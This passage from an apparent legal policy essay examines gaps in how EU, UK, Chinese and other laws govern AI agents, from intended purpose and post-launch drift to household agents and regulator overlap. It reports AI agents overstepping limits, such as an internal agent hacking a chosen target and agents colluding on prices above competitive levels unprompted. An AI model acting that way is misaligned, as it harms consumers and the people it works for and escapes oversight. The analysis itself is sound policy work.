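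The EU AI Act is unclear where it relies on a product's intended purpose. Suppose an employee tells a general office assistant to "fill the vacancy by Friday", and the assistant ranks the applicants. This is a high-risk use, but the assistant's legal status depends on how its provider presented it. Even if the provider consistently excluded recruitment, it is unclear whether the ranking is foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose, or a change of purpose that gives the employer the provider's duties.

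DLA Piper (2026) discusses another argument, that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its purpose by choosing what to do with it. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the reliance on a fixed purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", because an agent keeps finding new paths to its goal. The best reply is that a firm is bound by the purpose it states, so one that advertises its agent as a recruiter cannot later deny that it was meant for recruiting. The European Commission is also preparing guidelines on when another company takes over the provider's duties, and it can add new high-risk uses to the Act's list. The guidelines could clarify who is responsible for the ranking, but the Commission still cannot predict which uses an open goal will lead to.

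### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

Anthropic's experiments with a vending machine show why one assessment may not be enough. In the first, an agent running a shop in the company's office sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, the shop did much better with improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO". Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the same system then failed at the *Wall Street Journal*. An assessor who had watched only the improved shop in Anthropic's offices could easily have approved it for use at the newspaper.

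Checks made before launch can miss later changes in an agent's behaviour. Consumer law mostly avoids this problem because it judges how a business treats customers, whenever that happens. The problem affects pre-launch duties such as a data protection impact assessment or the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems. UK and EU data protection law calls for a review when the risk changes, and the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it is unclear how much an agent's behaviour must drift before either requirement applies.

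Firms that spoke to the DRCF suggested releasing an agent's capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time, because agents act much faster than people can review their actions. This works well for a company that controls its agent's tools, but less well if customers can connect new tools themselves, since each household then creates a setup nobody has tested. The AI Act leaves a gap here because it requires no conformity assessment, initial or later, for an ordinary shopping agent outside the high-risk class.

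### Open-source software at home

So far, a company has supplied the household agent. Suppose instead that the woman downloads free agent software, connects it to a model and runs it on her own computer. *Mind The Gap* argues that a deployer who wraps an openly available model in an agent loop and connects it to a live database has fundamentally changed the system. A business that did this would have to work out its duties as a provider or deployer, but a private person doing it at home generally has no such duties.

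Several exemptions together leave a gap. The EU AI Act's deployer duties do not apply to personal, non-professional use, and the Act largely exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to its transparency rules. The data protection laws of China, Singapore, the UK and the EU all have some exemption for personal or household activity.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not compensate the woman for a bad broadband contract even if she had bought the software.

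Hong Kong's privacy commissioner at least offers advice to people in her position. Five of the nine recommendations in the commissioner's guidance on agents also apply to individual users. They include giving the agent as little access as the task needs, keeping logs, and leaving a person in control of decisions that could seriously affect someone. The accompanying checklist suggests reading the agent's long-term memory regularly and withdrawing sensitive permissions promptly. The advice is sensible but not binding, and few people will check their agent's memory files regularly.

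A rule is missing here, and there are good reasons to leave part of the gap open. The woman bears many of the losses herself, and a regulator could hardly inspect home computers. Her bank, the broadband seller and the company that supplies the model still have their own duties, and she may be liable if her carelessness harms somebody. But these reasons are weaker when her agent sends a friend's medical emails to a stranger. The friend had no say in how the agent was set up, and the person who caused the leak may be exempt from data protection law and unable to pay compensation.

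### Harm between agents

An agent can obey its instructions and still contribute to harm when it interacts with other agents. The clearest example is in competition law. The DRCF cites controlled experiments in which agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, although nobody had told them to.

British and EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. If two firms' agents each learn, without communicating, that cutting prices is unprofitable, there may be no agreement to punish. The CMA can partly fill this gap in the prohibition, because after a market investigation it can impose remedies without proving that any firm broke the law. But these investigations take a long time, and a group of pricing agents could change its behaviour several times before one ended.

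EU law is easier to apply when one company links several agents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that agents supplying data to a decision-making system would be treated as part of that system when determining whether it is high-risk. A recruitment company could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among five small agents. This approach does not obviously extend to a customer's agent and a seller's agent, which belong to different parties with opposing interests.

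Suppose the household agent misstates how much data the family uses, and the seller's agent relies on this to recommend the wrong contract. Existing law on contracts and misrepresentation can deal with the mistake in principle, so the rule is unclear rather than missing, but it is difficult to prove where the error began. Point 4 of China's Opinions, as translated by Geopolitechs, sets out plans for research on agent identity, compliant payments and conflict resolution between agents. This research could eventually help with proof, but it gives the woman no right against the seller today.

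### One action, several regulators

The DRCF's example of a retail assistant shows how the regulators' remits overlap. The agent recommends a substitute for an out-of-stock product, applies a personalised discount, offers store credit and searches other websites to compare prices. Depending on the details, the discount and the credit decision could concern the data protection regulator, the store credit could concern the FCA, and the web search could concern Ofcom. If the agent hides a rival's better price, that may also concern the CMA.

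Most of the rules are clear enough on their own, but firms worry about how regulators will apply them together. For example, the data protection regulator wants firms to collect no more personal data than they need, while the FCA expects financial firms to recognise vulnerable customers, which may require asking them more questions. A firm can usually satisfy both, but a small one may struggle to work out how. Customers may also not know which company or regulator to contact.

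Regulators' responsibilities overlapped before agents. Several regulators already oversee banking apps, and a single AI regulator would still need to know about lending, privacy and advertising. Overlap can protect customers, since one authority may act when another does not. The greater risk is that each regulator waits for the others, which would leave clear rules unenforced. Firms asked the DRCF for common standards and an "issuer of record", a named party responsible for the agent. Naming a responsible company would also help customers, provided it had enough control over the agent to fix the problem.

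### Agents that never leave the developer

Lawyers disagree about how the EU AI Act's research exemption applies to internal agents such as the one in the Medicare breach. Britain and Australia have no general duty to monitor an unreleased agent or report what it does. The American state laws on frontier models cover internal use, but mainly for catastrophic risks.

Hacking is illegal whether or not anyone has released the agent that does it. But Britain's basic hacking offence, like Australia's computer offences, depends on intent and knowledge, which a developer may lack if its agent chose the target unexpectedly. The victim could sue for negligence, but would need to discover the intrusion and show a loss. If the agent took personal data, data protection law would probably apply to the developer. An agent that only read program files and left a test file behind might leave nobody with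 a strong claim.

### What does "cut my costs" authorise?

Rules written for agents can also leave some of these gaps. China's Opinions cover products like the household agent, since in point 22 the agencies promote agents for online shopping and bill payment. Point 6 calls for agents to stay within the user's authorisation, but somebody still has to decide what an instruction such as "cut my costs" authorises.

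The law on human agents has some experience with this. An assistant's authority normally covers what the employer expressly said and what is reasonably necessary to do it. Software is not a legal person, so courts could apply this test only by analogy, but it is a useful way to think about the five acts:

- Reading the bills is plainly necessary.
- Cancelling a subscription is probably authorised if nobody uses it, and doubtful if it is her daughter's music service.
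- The broadband contract may lower the monthly price but takes away her freedom to switch.
- Paying the fee raises her costs today in order to reduce them later.
- Passing on personal data is authorised, at most, as far as the seller needs it to quote a price.

The instruction tells the agent what to achieve but hardly anything about what the user would give up to achieve it. The user could set limits in advance, but the experiment with standing rules found that people tend to put such decisions off. The firms that spoke to the DRCF suggested asking users to renew their consent during a task. This would help with a goal that runs for months, but renewing permission to "cut costs" doesn't make the instruction any more specific.

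The provider could define the authorisation instead. In point 13 of the Opinions, the agencies encourage agent platforms and service providers to write user agreements that set out each side's rights and responsibilities. A provider could write in such an agreement that the customer authorises every act the agent considers useful for her goal. The agent would then almost never exceed its authorisation, and the duty in point 6 would protect almost nobody. A technology-neutral rule may be the better safeguard here. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers, and China's Civil Code also limits unfair standard terms. A court could use either law to reject such a broad authorisation, but only after a dispute.

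Agent-specific provisions work better when they name particular acts. For example, IMDA's checkpoint for payments is easier to apply than a general duty to respect the user's wishes, although it is only guidance. The American model law on electronic transactions shows that a narrow provision about electronic agents can also work as binding law.

Even under a precise rule, cost can be a matter of judgement. Suppose the woman pays £35 a month for broadband, and the new two-year contract costs £25 a month in the first year and £45 in the second, plus a £20 fee at the start. She would save £100 in the first year but pay £20 more over the two years. Point 6 does not settle whether the agent stayed within its authorisation. If the agent had to show her the two-year total before accepting, she could decide for herself.
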